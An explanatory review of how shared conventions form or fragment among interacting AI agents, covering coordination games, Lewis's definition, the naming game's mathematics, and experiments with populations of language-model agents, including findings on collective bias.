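# Convergence and fragmentation of conventions among interacting AI agents

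## What counts as a shared convention among AI agents?

A convention is one of several workable ways of doing something, which each member of a group follows because it expects the others to follow it. Driving on the left is a convention in Australia, and so is using the word "bread" for bread in English. AI agents, programs that pursue tasks by taking actions and exchanging messages, need conventions for the same reason people do. An agent that orders parts from another company's agent has to use names the other can interpret, a message format it can read, and a form of payment it will take. A population of agents has converged when all of them use the same convention for a job, and has fragmented when two or more incompatible conventions persist in different parts of it.

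Most current agents combine a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, with ordinary code that lets the model use tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), defines such an agent by a loop in which it plans a step, acts, observes the outcome, and repeats. A program that answers one prompt and stops doesn't count. The loop matters for conventions because an agent that observes a failed exchange can try something else next time. Reid and colleagues expect agents from different companies to deal with one another more and more, sometimes with unknown counterparties. A manager can set the format that agents use within one company, but perhaps nobody can set it for agents from different companies.

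Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "miscoordination" for cases where agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal. They describe incompatible strategies as one form of miscoordination and include norms and conventions among the remedies that deserve research.

### The coordination game

Suppose one agent sends another a delivery date, "03/04". An agent that puts the day first means 3 April by it, and an agent that puts the month first means 4 March. Neither order is better. The agents gain only if both use the same one:

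| | Agent B: day first | Agent B: month first |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A: day first** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent A: month first** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's. This is a coordination game because the parties gain by choosing alike and could agree on more than one choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) has the same table for two people who want to meet for dinner and do not care which of two restaurants they meet in.

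Take the cell in which both agents put the day first. If A alone changes, its gain falls from 1 to 0, and the same goes for B, so neither has a reason to move. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium. The cell in which both put the month first is stable for the same reason. (There is also a fragile equilibrium in which each agent tosses a fair coin and they match half the time. It collapses as soon as one agent leans slightly towards one order, because the other then does best by always choosing that order.)

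Nothing in the table favors one stable outcome over the other. Swapping the labels leaves the payoffs unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs for putting the day first is an equally good argument for putting the month first. Two rational agents who know the whole table, and know that the other knows it, still cannot deduce which to choose. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general theory of how rational players select an equilibrium. For this game, the theory prescribes the coin toss, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Something outside the table has to break the tie, such as experience of earlier meetings or one option standing out as a focal point.

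The gains from a shared convention need not be equal. A firm that designed one of two protocols may get a payoff of 2 when everyone uses it and only 1 when everyone uses the rival protocol, while a competitor's payoffs are reversed. This is still a coordination game because both firms prefer agreeing on the other's protocol to not agreeing at all, even though they disagree about which protocol is better.

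### Lewis's definition

The American philosopher David Lewis built his book *Convention* (1969) on such games. His first definition allowed no exceptions. The final one, which Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, reproduce, does. It concerns a regularity, R, in how the members of a population behave in a situation that keeps recurring. R is a convention if, in almost every instance of that situation:

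1. almost all members act in line with R;
2. almost all of them expect almost all the others to do so;
3. almost all of them rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
4. provided that almost everyone follows R, almost everyone wants any remaining member to follow it too;
5. there is a rival regularity, R′, that almost nobody could follow at the same time as R, and almost everyone would want any remaining member to follow R′ if almost everyone else did.

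Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Under this definition, a convention is both self-sustaining and arbitrary. It sustains itself without enforcement because each member has a reason to conform if it expects the others to, and its conforming confirms their expectations of it. It is arbitrary because the population could have settled on R′ instead and would have had just as much reason to stick to it.

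Philosophers have disputed nearly every clause, and two of their amendments help with AI agents. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that their language is the only possible one. Their language is surely still conventional, so the parties to a convention need not know that an alternative exists. Researchers therefore don't have to settle what a language model knows before calling its habits conventions. Other critics, including Cailin O'Connor, treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely each solution was to emerge. This fits language models, since a model may favor some options before it interacts with anyone.

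The word "expects" is harder to do without. Whether a program expects anything is debatable, but the word can at least describe a pattern of behaviour, for which there is some evidence. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had language-model agents play a repeated game in which two agents scored points if they named the same letter. They then compared how well two simple rules described the agents' choices. One rule picks the letter that recent partners have used most, and the other picks the letter that has scored best for the agent. The rule about partners fitted better, as it would if the agents acted on expectations. This evidence is a little weaker than it seems, because the prompt told each agent to work out from its history which letter was most likely to succeed.

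### Laws, moral norms and better solutions

A useful test for a convention is whether an agent would change its behaviour if all the others changed theirs.

Unlike a convention, a law can give people a reason to comply whatever others do, because breaking it carries a penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of a ban on naked sunbathing at public beaches. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, describes a legal norm as an explicit, mandatory rule that the state establishes and backs with formal penalties. A rule can be both a law and a convention. The law sets which side of the road to drive on, but most drivers would keep to it even without police, because of the oncoming cars. If a law required companies to keep records of their agents' transactions, fear of a fine would be reason enough to keep them, while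 the choice of a file format that everyone else's software can open would be a convention.

Moral norms, in Bicchieri's account, are unconditional. Someone can reasonably excuse not paying dues by saying that nobody else pays, but a soldier can't excuse killing prisoners by saying that other soldiers did it. Similarly, an agent's date format should depend on what other agents are doing, but its refusal to help with a fraud should not.

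These distinctions are not sharp in practice. In *Social Norms*, the economist H. Peyton Young (2007) notes that some customs persist only because people need to coordinate, while others, such as queuing, also persist because anyone who cuts in angers the people behind. He uses one word for both kinds because he sees so many gradations between them.

A technically superior solution differs from a convention in another way. If an option is better whatever the others choose, like a faster way for an agent to sort its own files, no convention is needed. When the gain depends on matching, agents can settle on the worse option. If the table instead gave two agents 2 each for both putting the day first, both putting the month first would still be stable, since an agent that switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. Young argues that such rules grow out of historical accident and accumulated precedent,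 not a society's choice of the most efficient rule, and that an inferior rule is hard to dislodge once expectations have formed around it. A protocol's use by most agents is therefore weak evidence that it is good.

### Meanings, protocols and money

Agents need conventions of at least three kinds, and a mismatch does different damage in each. Conventions of meaning tie names and words to things, and a mismatch in them can pass unnoticed. If a buyer writes "03/04" to mean 3 April and the seller reads it as March 4, both accept the date and the goods arrive a month early. Mismatches in message protocols, which are published rules for the form and order of messages between systems, tend to be easier to notice because software usually rejects a message in the wrong form. A mismatch in means of payment can prevent a trade even when two agents understand each other completely, because the seller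 may refuse a currency that it can't spend elsewhere. Young remarks that where gold is the accepted money, trying to do business with glass beads is a waste of time.

Some conventions come from a firm or standards body, which publishes a protocol that developers build agents to follow. Others form among the agents themselves. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) designed experiments to isolate this second route, using a version of the naming game, a standard model of how groups come to share a name. They drew two language-model agents at random from a population and had each pick a name from a list. A match raised both agents' scores, and a mismatch lowered them. The agents earned nothing for agreement across the whole population, and their prompts did not mention that a population existed, so any name the whole group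 came to share had to emerge from interactions between pairs.

Young adds a third origin, in which people carry a rule over from one kind of interaction to a related one. This is probably the origin of most conventions among AI agents. Bertrand Russell doubted that language could have begun by agreement, since elders who could not yet speak could not have agreed to call a cow a cow. Agents that run on language models do not face this difficulty, because they start out knowing English, Mandarin and other languages and can use them to discuss which protocol to adopt.

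Imposed and emergent conventions also overlap. A published standard becomes a convention in Lewis's sense only when developers or agents come to expect others to use it. How far anyone can impose a convention depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems governed by a single organisation, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments, where agents run on public infrastructure with no central authority. In open environments, the publisher of a protocol cannot force others to adopt it.

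### Measuring convergence and fragmentation

The simplest measure is the pairwise success rate, the share of meetings between two agents in which both make the same choice. It describes how well the agents' dealings go. To describe the state of the population one can count the conventions that survive, but a plain count treats a lone holdout like half the population. The effective number of conventions corrects for this. If $p_i$ is the share of agents that use convention $i$, then

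$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If fifteen of sixteen agents use one name and the other agent uses a different one, the count is 2 and the effective number is about 1.13. If eight agents use each name, both are exactly 2. The sum in the formula is the chance that two agents, drawn independently at random, use the same convention. The effective number is therefore roughly the inverse of the success rate agents would have in a large well-mixed population, where any two agents are equally likely to meet.

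Real agents rarely mix so freely, and when they don't, the success rate can be high even though the population is divided. Suppose sixteen warehouse agents work in two groups of eight, and one group calls a certain crate "P7" while the other calls it "blue". Within each group every agent deals with every other, which makes 28 pairs per group. A single link between the groups brings the total to 57 pairs. If all pairs meet equally often, 56 meetings in 57 succeed, a rate of 98 per cent, and fourteen of the sixteen agents never see a failure. Yet the effective number of names is 2, the highest possible with two names, because the population is evenly split. If the operator now lets any agent deal with any other, only 56 of the 120 possible pairs share a name, and the success rate falls to 47 per cent even though no agent has changed its behaviour.

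Mehdizadeh and Hilbert had sixteen agents play a letter game on fixed networks in which each agent had three contacts. On networks with tight clusters and long paths between them, the average success rate near the end of the runs was between 0.89 and 0.94, depending on how many past meetings the agents took into account. This was statistically no different from the rate on networks without such clusters, but clearly more letters survived on the clustered networks. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed this difference. The count of surviving letters is somewhat crude because it includes any letter that appeared in the last 50 meetings, so a letter chosen once counts as much as one established in a whole cluster.

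Under Lewis's definition, two conventions are rivals only if they apply to the same situation and nobody could follow both at once. Conventions therefore have to be counted separately for each task. Using one protocol to query databases and another to take payments does not make a population of agents fragmented, because the two protocols do different jobs.

Incompatibility also comes in degrees, because of converters: devices, programs or intermediaries that let users of different standards deal with each other. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, recalls that New South Wales and Victoria long had different rail gauges. Trains could still run between Sydney and Melbourne, but each needed a mechanical switch on the way. In the payoff table, a converter replaces the zeros with the gain from a match minus the loss from conversion. If each side loses 0.1, two mismatched agents still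 get 0.9 each, and they have little reason to give up their own conventions. In the warehouse, if one of the two linked agents learns the other group's name for the crate and uses it on that link, all 57 pairs succeed and both names remain in use.

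## How can purely local dealings produce one convention for all?

Suppose a group of warehouse agents has no name for a certain crate, and no manager supplies one. The agents meet two at a time, and none can see the other meetings. They might end up with one name, or they might keep using several. The computer scientist Luc Steels introduced the naming game in 1995 to study such problems. In his version, according to the review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), each agent develops a private vocabulary at random. The agents then align their vocabularies over many conversations, because they have to understand each other to cooperate.

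### The minimal naming game

Most later work builds on a simpler version, which Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues introduced in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006). Each agent keeps a list of names for the crate, and all the lists start empty. At every step, chance picks one agent as the speaker and another as the hearer. They follow these rules:

1. The speaker says a name picked at random from its list. If the list is empty, it invents a name.
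2. If the hearer has that name on its list, the meeting succeeds, and both agents delete all their other names.
3. If the hearer doesn't have the name, the meeting fails, and the hearer adds it.

Earlier versions also gave every name a weight, which rose after a success and fell after a failure. Baronchelli (2017) explains in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* that agents reach agreement without the weights. The game still needs some feedback, such as the speaker pointing at the crate after a failure so that the hearer learns what the new name refers to. The model also assumes so many possible names that two agents never invent the same one.

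Here is one possible run with four agents:

| Meeting | Speaker → hearer | Name | Result | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 | blue (new) | failure | blue | blue | – | – |
| 2 | 3 → 4 | P7 (new) | failure | blue | blue | P7 | P7 |
| 3 | 2 → 3 | blue | failure | blue | blue | P7, blue | P7 |
| 4 | 4 → 1 | P7 | failure | blue, P7 | blue | P7, blue | P7 |
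| 5 | 3 → 1 | blue | success | blue | blue | blue | P7 |
| 6 | 2 → 4 | blue | failure | blue | blue | blue | P7, blue |
| 7 | 4 → 3 | blue | success | blue | blue | blue | blue |

The name "blue" won by chance. In meeting 5, agent 3 had both names and could just as easily have said "P7", which would have put P7 ahead by three agents to one. In meeting 7, agent 4 could also have said "P7". Agent 3 would then have added P7 to its list, and the contest would have continued.

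After meeting 7, however, no meeting can change anyone's list, because every speaker can only say "blue", every hearer already has it, and nobody has another name to delete. As long as a population is divided, some possible meeting would change a list.

Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues use this to prove that the population will reach agreement with probability 1. From any state, one agent could speak twice to each of the others, using the same name every time. A hearer that lacks the name learns it the first time, and the second time both agents delete all their other names. With N agents this takes 2(N − 1) meetings. If p is the chance of such a sequence, the chance that the agents are still divided after k stretches of that length is at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. But p is tiny, so the proof doesn't give a useful estimate of how long agreement takes. With four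 agents there are twelve ways to pick a speaker and a hearer, so any particular sequence of six meetings has about one chance in three million.

### How long agreement takes

For that, researchers turned to simulations, which show three phases in a large well-mixed population.

In the first phase, the agents invent names. An agent invents one only if it is the speaker in its first meeting, when its list is still empty. Otherwise it learns one as a hearer. The two roles are equally likely, so a population of 1,000 produces about 500 names. In the second phase, these names spread. Two agents rarely have a name in common, so hardly any meetings succeed, and the lists grow longer although no new names appear. The third phase is a collapse, in which one name becomes more common than the others and the success rate rises sharply to 1.

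The collapse looks more sudden in larger populations. In simulations by Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, the number of meetings grew roughly as N^(3/2) for the whole process but only as N^(5/4) for the jump in the success rate, where N is the number of agents. A developer watching the success rate of a large population would see almost no progress for a long time and could easily conclude that the agents were failing to agree.

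The exponent 3/2 comes from the length of the lists at their peak. Suppose that each agent then has k names. About N/2 different names are in circulation, so the chance that a hearer has the one it hears is roughly k divided by N/2, or 2k/N. A failure adds one name to one list. A success removes nearly k names from each of two lists. At the peak, the gains and losses balance:

$$1 - \frac{2k}{N} \approx \frac{2k}{N} \cdot 2k$$

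For large N the left side is close to 1, which makes k about √N/2. The population as a whole then has about N^(3/2)/2 entries on its lists. Once every agent has a name, a meeting can add at most one entry, so it takes on the order of N^(3/2) meetings to build the lists up. (The calculation treats all names as equally common, which they are not, but the simulations give the same exponent.)

The argument for the time from the peak to agreement is looser. Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (2008), in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics*, reason that practically every agent needs at least one success before the population can agree, because agents delete names only after a success. The success rate stays near 1/√N for a long time after the peak, and a given agent has a chance of about 1/N of being picked for a given role. Its chance of a success in any one meeting is therefore around 1/N^(3/2),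 and it takes about N^(3/2) log N meetings for the last agent to have its first success. The simulations neither confirmed nor ruled out the logarithmic factor. To check the argument, Baronchelli and colleagues started half the agents with one name and half with another. The success rate is then substantial from the beginning, so the argument predicts agreement after about N log N meetings, which is what they found.

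A population of 10,000 agents needs about 1,000 times as many meetings as one of 100, and much of that increase comes from having more agents. If a round is defined as one meeting per agent in the population, the number of rounds grows only as √N, or tenfold in this case. The lists also get about ten times longer at their peak. These figures are for well-mixed populations, and they change when each agent can only meet a few others.

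Mathematicians have confirmed part of this. Foxall (2017), in *The Naming Game on the complete graph*, proved that agreement takes at least about √N rounds, but did not prove a matching upper bound, because the collapse from many names to a few is hard to analyse. Foxall also proved that once only two names remain, the remaining rounds number at most about 3.1 times the natural logarithm of N in a large population. For 1,000 agents that would be a little over 20. If agents remembered only the last name they heard, as in the classic voter model, the same contest would take a number of rounds proportional to N. Keeping a list of names is faster because it favours the majority name. An agent that hears a rare name once keeps its old name as well, and will probably drop the rare one at its next success.

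### Agents that don't always commit

The minimal game assumes that agents commit to a name as soon as it works. Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Non-equilibrium phase transition in negotiation dynamics* (2007). In their model, after a success, both agents delete their other names with probability β and otherwise change nothing. The original game is the case β = 1, and at β = 0 nobody deletes a name, so everyone ends up with all of them. In a large well-mixed population, agreement breaks down when β falls below one third.

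The reason for this number is easiest to see when only "blue" and "P7" are left. Some agents then have only blue on their lists, some have only P7, and some have both. Call the number of blue-only agents minus the number of P7-only agents blue's lead. When a blue-only agent meets a P7-only agent, the hearer adds the other's name, and either is equally likely to be the hearer. When two agents with both names meet, they are equally likely to settle on either. On average, then, these meetings don't change the lead. That leaves meetings between an agent with one name and an agent with both. For a blue-only agent they go as follows:

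| Speaker | Name | Chance | Average change in blue's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent with blue only | blue | 1/2 | +β |
| agent with both names | blue | 1/4 | +β |
| agent with both names | P7 | 1/4 | −1 |

In the first two rows, the agent with both names commits to blue with probability β. In the last row, the blue-only agent learns P7, so it is no longer blue-only. On average, the number of blue-only agents changes by ¾β − ¼ per meeting, which is an increase if β is above one third. The same holds for P7-only agents when they meet agents with both names. Since the name with more exclusive users has more of these meetings, a small lead grows when β is above one third and shrinks when it is below.

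Below the threshold, the population stays in a mixed state. For β = 0.2, the equations for the three groups settle at about 21 per cent of agents using only blue, 21 per cent using only P7, and 58 per cent keeping both. Individual agents keep changing their lists, but the shares stay about the same. If the agents start with empty lists, more than two names can survive, and the number rises steeply as β falls further. Above the threshold, agreement takes longer the closer β is to one third. The threshold does not seem to depend much on free mixing, since *A Bird's-Eye View of Naming Game Dynamics* (2020) also reports a value close to one third for agents on a square grid.

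### Language models as hearers

In these models, the researcher sets β. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, instead measured how readily language models commit. They kept the rules of the minimal game but let a language model make the hearer's decision. The model saw the hearer's list and the name it had just heard, then answered yes or no. After a yes, both agents kept only that name, and after a no, the hearer added it to its list. Unlike the language models in the experiments on memory, these had no record of past meetings apart from the list.

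A language model can make two kinds of error here, so its behaviour takes two rates to describe:

- π is the chance of a yes when the name is already on the hearer's list. It does the job of β.
- φ is the chance of a yes when the name is not on the list. The hearer then throws away all its own names for one it has never heard before.

The original game has π = 1 and φ = 0. To find the condition for agreement when φ is above 0, only the last row of the table above has to change. An agent with both names says "P7" to a blue-only agent. With probability φ the hearer accepts, and both agents end up with P7 alone, so blue loses one exclusive user and P7 gains two. The average change in that row is now −(1 + 2φ) instead of −1. Adding up the rows gives ¾π − ¼(1 + 2φ), so a lead grows if

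$$3\pi - 2\phi - 1 > 0$$

When φ = 0, this is the old threshold of one third. If agents say yes to everything, both rates are 1 and the left side is 0. Each hearer then copies whatever it hears, as in the voter model, and only chance moves the population towards agreement.

De Nobili and colleagues ran the game with 150 agents on three small models that anyone can download: Meta's llama3.1:8b, Mistral AI's mistral:7b and Microsoft's phi3:14b. They varied the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.05 (hardly random) to 2.0 (very random). The rates differed a lot:

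| Model | Temperature | π | φ | 3π − 2φ − 1 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral | all | about 1 | about 0 | about 2 | agreement at much the same speed throughout |
| llama | 0.05 | about 1 | falls during the run | positive for any φ below 1 | agreement |
| llama | 2.0 | about 0.55 | about 0.5 at first, then falls | about −0.35 at first, positive once φ is below 0.33 | agreement, about four times slower |
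| phi3 | 0.05 | about 0.75 | about 0 | about 1.25 | unfinished after 175,000 meetings |
| phi3 | 2.0 | about 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.05 | about −0.2 (−0.1 with φ = 0) | agreement |

Both phi3 results look like the wrong way round. At temperature 2.0 phi3 fails the condition, yet its agents agree.

This is possible because the condition describes the average movement of an infinitely large population. However low π is, agents that all have the same single name cannot leave that state, since nobody has a second name to offer. As long as π is above zero, a lucky run of meetings can bring a finite population to that state, as in the proof for the original game. Failing the condition only means that the average pull is away from it. For phi3 the pull is weak, and 150 agents are few enough for chance to overcome it. The rates also change during a run, while the formula treats them as constant. De Nobili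 and colleagues suggest looking for a lasting split in larger populations of phi3 agents at high temperature, but they did not run that experiment.

At temperature 0.05, phi3 easily meets the condition but gets stuck with very long lists. Its agents averaged about 34 entries each after some 70,000 meetings and still had more than 30 at the end, while llama and mistral agents never averaged more than about five. The condition predicts only whether one name will pull ahead of another when two are left, not how long the agents will take to get down to two. De Nobili and colleagues also report only about seven different names in the population over much of this period, which is puzzling because an agent can't have 34 different names if there are only seven. Either the lists contained repeats or the runs differed so much that the averages don't describe any typical run.

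The paper's abstract nevertheless states that "consensus is always reached", which is too strong. In the plots of agreement times, arrows mark settings where at least one run ended without consensus, so the true time is longer than the one shown. A fairer summary would be that no setting produced a clearly permanent split, but some phi3 runs ended before it was clear whether they would reach consensus, even though they lasted 175,000 meetings, almost 100 times N^(3/2) for 150 agents.

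The wording of the experiment's question is also a problem. It asked the models "Do we add w to the list?", with the name in place of w. If the name is already on the list, the literally correct answer is no, but the experiment counts that answer as a failure to commit. Phi3's low π may therefore partly reflect a sensible reading of an odd question. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that another wording could shift the rates, but they didn't test any. The numbers in the table therefore apply only to each model with that prompt, and developers who wanted to use the condition would have to measure both rates again for their own prompts.

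The experiment provides weaker evidence on how agreement times grow with population size. Averaged over temperatures, the fitted exponents were 1.61 for llama, 1.28 for mistral and 1.59 for phi3, roughly in line with 3/2. But the populations only ranged from 50 to 150 agents, and the phi3 figure is a lower bound because some runs did not finish.

### When one convention is safer and another is better

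Which convention a population adopts hardly matters when the options are equally good, as with names for a crate, but it does matter when they differ in quality, as protocols and currencies can. In the early 1990s, game theorists studied which convention a population ends up with if its members usually respond sensibly to what others do but sometimes make mistakes.

*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models players who see only part of what others did in the past, choose the best reply to it, and occasionally make mistakes. They don't need the common knowledge that Lewis's definition requires. The population could stay with any convention it reached if nobody made mistakes, but mistakes eventually make it leave every convention, some much sooner than others. If mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time in one convention over the long run.

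Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, identified this convention as the risk-dominant one, a term from Harsanyi and Selten's theory, for symmetric games with two players, two options and two stable outcomes. In such games, an option is risk-dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option. It need not be the option with the higher payoff when everyone chooses it.

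A standard example is the stag hunt. It takes two hunters to catch a stag, while each can catch hares alone, though they catch fewer if both are after hares. Rasmus Bokrantz uses these payoffs in an essay on Young's model:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt has two stable outcomes: both players hunt stag, or both hunt hare. Everyone would be better off with stag. But if a share q of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter can expect a payoff of 4q and a hare hunter 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so stag is the better choice only if q is above two thirds. At q = ½, a stag hunter expects 2 and a hare hunter expects 2.5, so hare is risk-dominant.

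Suppose thirty hunters each choose the best reply to what the whole group did the season before, but each makes a mistake one time in a hundred. If everyone hunts stag, eleven simultaneous mistakes bring the share of stag hunters below two thirds, and everyone else then switches to hare. If everyone hunts hare, it takes twenty-one such mistakes to get back to stag. The second event is more than 10^20 times rarer, so in the long run the group hunts hare almost all the time.

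This reasoning assumes that mistakes are equally likely under both conventions. If hunters made a mistake only once in a million times when everyone hunted stag, because they had more to lose, the eleven mistakes would be rarer than the twenty-one and stag would win in the long run. Llama accepted unfamiliar names less and less often as its population approached agreement, which gives some reason to doubt that error rates are constant in language models.

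A more practical objection is that a group may never reach the long run. Eleven of thirty hunters make a mistake in the same season about once in 200 trillion seasons. AI agents can meet far more often than hunters, but this helps little, because doubling the group to sixty makes the wait nearly a trillion times longer. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, accepts the objection for large populations in which anyone may meet anyone. In such populations, historical accident largely determines which convention people follow.

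Ellison replies that the wait can be much shorter when players deal only with a few neighbours. Suppose the thirty hunters stand in a ring and each hunts only with the two next to them. A hunter with one neighbour who hunts hare does better to hunt hare too, because only half of their neighbours hunt stag, which is less than the two thirds needed to make stag the better choice. If two adjacent hunters hunt hare by mistake in the same season, that is enough to start hare spreading in both directions. Such a pair turns up about once in 330 seasons, and the whole ring can be hunting hare some fourteen seasons later. Stag can't spread back in the same way, because a hunter between two hare hunters needs both to switch before stag is the better choice.

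## Do populations of language models settle on one convention?

In the naming game, the researcher decides how agents choose names. A language model has learned its own ways of choosing from its training text, and these might not lead a group to agree. In most experiments so far, groups of language-model agents have settled on one option, often within a few dozen meetings per agent, though some groups have not. The winning option is often far from random.

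### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

Ashery and colleagues built each population from 24 copies of one language model. They tested three models from Meta (Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) and one from Anthropic (Claude-3.5-Sonnet). In each meeting, two agents each picked one of ten letters at the same time and then saw the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

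The prompt described a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", listed the choices and points from the agent's last five meetings, and ended with the question of which letter Player 1 should pick. Nothing in it indicated that the agent's partner kept changing. The researchers shuffled the ten letters for each agent at every meeting, so agents could not coordinate by picking whichever came first.

Most early meetings failed. Then one letter became more common and quickly replaced the others. With three of the four models, the whole population shared a letter by round 15, after about 30 meetings per agent. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer.

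Populations of 200 agents needed about as many rounds to agree as populations of 24. In the minimal naming game, the number of rounds grows with the square root of the population size, so 200 agents would need almost three times as many. That growth comes from larger populations inventing more names, whereas here the pool stayed at ten letters. Populations that could use all 26 letters also agreed, but this is weaker evidence. Agents with no memory overwhelmingly picked "A", which the ten-letter pool left out, so the 26-letter populations were close to agreement from the start.

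### How neutral agents come to favour one letter

Some of the ten letters won much more often than the one run in ten expected if all were equivalent, and the letters that won most often differed between models. This is partly to be expected for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, whose agents already preferred some letters when their memories were empty. Claude and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference at first, but their populations still settled on some letters more often than others. Ashery and colleagues use the term "collective bias" for a group settling on one option more often than its members' own first choices would predict.

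To find the source of the bias, they reduced the pool to two letters, Q and M, and measured how Llama 3.1 chose after each possible history. An agent with no memory picked M 50.8 per cent of the time. The table shows the chance that an agent picks M in its second or third meeting:

| Agent's history | Last partner picked M | Last partner picked Q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| one match | 0.990 | 0.003 | 0.993 |
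| one mismatch | 0.951 | 0.005 | 0.956 |
| two matches | 0.999 | 0.011 | 1.010 |
| mismatch, then match | 1.000 | 0.004 | 1.004 |
| match, then mismatch | 0.936 | 0.159 | 1.095 |
| two mismatches | 0.848 | 0.549 | 1.397 |

The two histories in each row are mirror images, with Q and M swapped. An agent that treated the letters alike would therefore have a sum of 1 in every row. (The published table has 0.0951 in place of 0.951, which must be a misprint, because the chances of Q and M would not add up to 1.)

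After one meeting, agents almost always pick the letter their partner just picked, whether M or Q. On average they choose M 48.7 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from half. After two mismatches, agents copy their last partner 85 per cent of the time if that partner picked M, but only 45 per cent of the time if it picked Q. Averaged over all eight histories, the chance of M in the third meeting is 56.3 per cent, and agents with two mismatches account for nearly four fifths of the excess over half. From then on, agents see M in successful meetings more often than Q, which makes them pick M even more.

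The claim that agents are unbiased at first is uncertain. Choosing M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials is compatible with no preference, but also with a true rate of almost 52 per cent. Even the minimal naming game can turn a small preference into a large advantage if the population is big enough. A group that settled on the option its members initially chose less often would be stronger evidence for collective bias, because amplifying a preference can't reverse it.

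### Why larger groups are more predictable

A second study by the same team, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), also found such reversals. Flint, the lead author, previously published as Ashery. The team wanted to study groups far too large to run with a live model. With two words and a memory of five meetings, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states, so the researchers gave the model each state once, recorded how likely it was to pick each word, and had simulated agents choose with those probabilities.

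The shortcut seems to be accurate. In a preprint, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared the recorded probabilities for 64 memory states with 1,000 live answers for each. Four of the 64 differed significantly, about as many as expected by chance. Whole groups run with live models gave similar results in the three cases they checked.

The main study tested four models (Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B) on eleven pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman". The team chose words with social meaning because earlier research had linked them to bias in language models. Groups sometimes amplified their members' preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed a preference that their members did not have. Llama agents with no memory preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Agents of all four models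 had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet Phi and QwQ groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents had to choose between "White" and "African", the share of agreeing groups that chose "African" rose with their size:

| Agents in the group | Share settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
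| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The population size above which the result was certain was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". The simulations went up to a million agents, according to a university press release by Quadir.

In a group of three, one or two lucky matches can decide which word wins. In a large group, thousands of agents have their first meetings before any word has spread far, so luck averages out and the model's general tendencies decide. Flint and colleagues describe the limit of an infinitely large group with a mean-field equation, which tracks shares of the population instead of individual agents. If $x_k$ is the share of agents in memory state $k$, then

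$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\, x_i x_j - x_k$$

The product $x_i x_j$ is the chance that a randomly chosen agent is in state $i$ and its partner in state $j$. $P_k(i,j)$ is the chance that their meeting puts the first agent in state $k$, and it follows from the recorded probabilities. The sum over all pairs of states is therefore the rate at which agents enter state $k$. The term $-x_k$ is the rate at which they leave it, because every meeting replaces an agent's memory state with a new one. (If the new state is also $k$, the sum adds the agent back.)

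All agents start with empty memories. With the probabilities for Q and M above, they then enter the state "both picked M" at a rate of 0.508 × 0.508, or about 0.258, and the state "both picked Q" at a rate of about 0.242. Each of the 1,365 states has one such equation. The equations contain no randomness, so the same starting point always leads to the same result.

Once all agents agree on a word, the shares no longer change as long as agents that remember only that word keep picking it. Flint and colleagues calculated what happens to this agreement if a few agents deviate. The agreement is stable if the deviations die out. When Llama agents choose between "American" and "Mexican", only agreement on "Mexican" is stable. When GPT-4o agents choose between "White" and "African", agreement on either word is stable, but a group that starts with empty memories ends up agreeing on "African". A large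 GPT-4o group that already shared "White" could therefore keep it.

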